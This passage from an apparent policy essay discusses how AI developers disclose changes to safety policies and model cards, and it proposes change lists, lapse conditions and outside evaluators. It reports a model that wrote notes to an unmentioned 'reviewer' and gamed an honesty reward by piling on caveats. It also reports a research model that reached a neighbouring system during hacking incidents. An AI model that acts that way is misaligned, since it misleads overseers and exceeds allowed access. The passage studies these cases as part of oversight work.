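Readers also need to know what changed after publication. Zhu found that when developers revised their published safety rules, their own accounts of the revisions did not properly identify 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% under a more lenient standard, which accepts any mention of the affected commitment, even without the direction or substance of the change. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, developers failed to disclose 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

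The fullest record of changes is a redline, a copy of the document with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic publishes one with each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk. This helps because the company issued three new versions in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026. Zhu traced one earlier revision in full and found all five material changes marked in the redline. A reader with only Anthropic's written summaries of that revision would have missed two by the strict standard.

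A redline shows every change but not which ones matter, so it works best with a short list of the important changes. It would be little help in comparing cards for two different models, because developers rewrite so much of the text. For that comparison, they should list each threshold, definition and test they changed since the last card, with the old and new versions side by side.

Entries in a list of changes must be specific. The list at the front of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a July 2025 entry, "Added footnote 28", that gives no indication of what the footnote contains. In a better entry, from September, Anthropic wrote that it had corrected the results of a named test and had already published the right numbers in another document on 5 August. The entry also shows that the card kept the wrong numbers for four weeks after Anthropic had published the right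 ones. A correction in the company's September 2026 post on the hacking incidents gives both versions, stating that the internal research model had gained access to one neighbouring system, not several.

Regulators could require such lists. California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their safety rules, but Zhu points out that a justification can explain why a document changed without listing the changes. Regulators could also require authors to state when a conclusion will stop applying. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. For example, a risk rating that assumes a model has no internet access would lapse when the developer gives it access.

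### Box-ticking and the unexpected

The main objection to these rules is that they could destroy the information they are meant to preserve. An author with dozens of fields to fill will reuse acceptable phrases, as many companies seem to have done in the risk sections of their annual reports. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Fixed fields also cover only what their designers thought of, which is already a weakness of scores.

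In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. A standard reporting form would have had no field for this behavior. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Human authors could respond in much the same way to a rule that rewards them for admitting uncertainty.

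Developers may respond with boilerplate, so it is better to ask for facts than attitudes. "How many transcripts did you search?" is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Describe the limitations of your monitoring". For the same reason, it helps to keep the list short and drop items if every developer gives the same answer.

The rules could require a free-text field for unexpected observations. The instruction "Describe the three observations that surprised your staff most, and what you did about each" would work better than "Were there any surprises?", which authors can answer with "no". Staff would nearly always have something to report, so an empty field would look suspicious.

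But nobody outside the company can tell whether those three observations were the most surprising. A developer could describe three harmless quirks and leave out the observation that alarmed its staff, and its lawyers would have good reason to prefer that. Even honest authors will miss things they have come to regard as normal.

An outside evaluator with the same transcripts could reduce this problem by writing its own list before seeing the developer's. Suppose the developer lists ten surprises, the evaluator lists eight, and four appear on both lists. The developer has then found half of the evaluator's eight. If it also found half of all the surprises, there were about 20 in total. The two lists contain 14 different surprises, so about six are missing from both.

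This estimate assumes that the two groups noticed surprises independently and that every surprise was equally easy to notice. But both groups will tend to notice the most obvious ones, so the number missed is probably higher than the estimate. The comparison also fails if the developer withholds the relevant transcripts.
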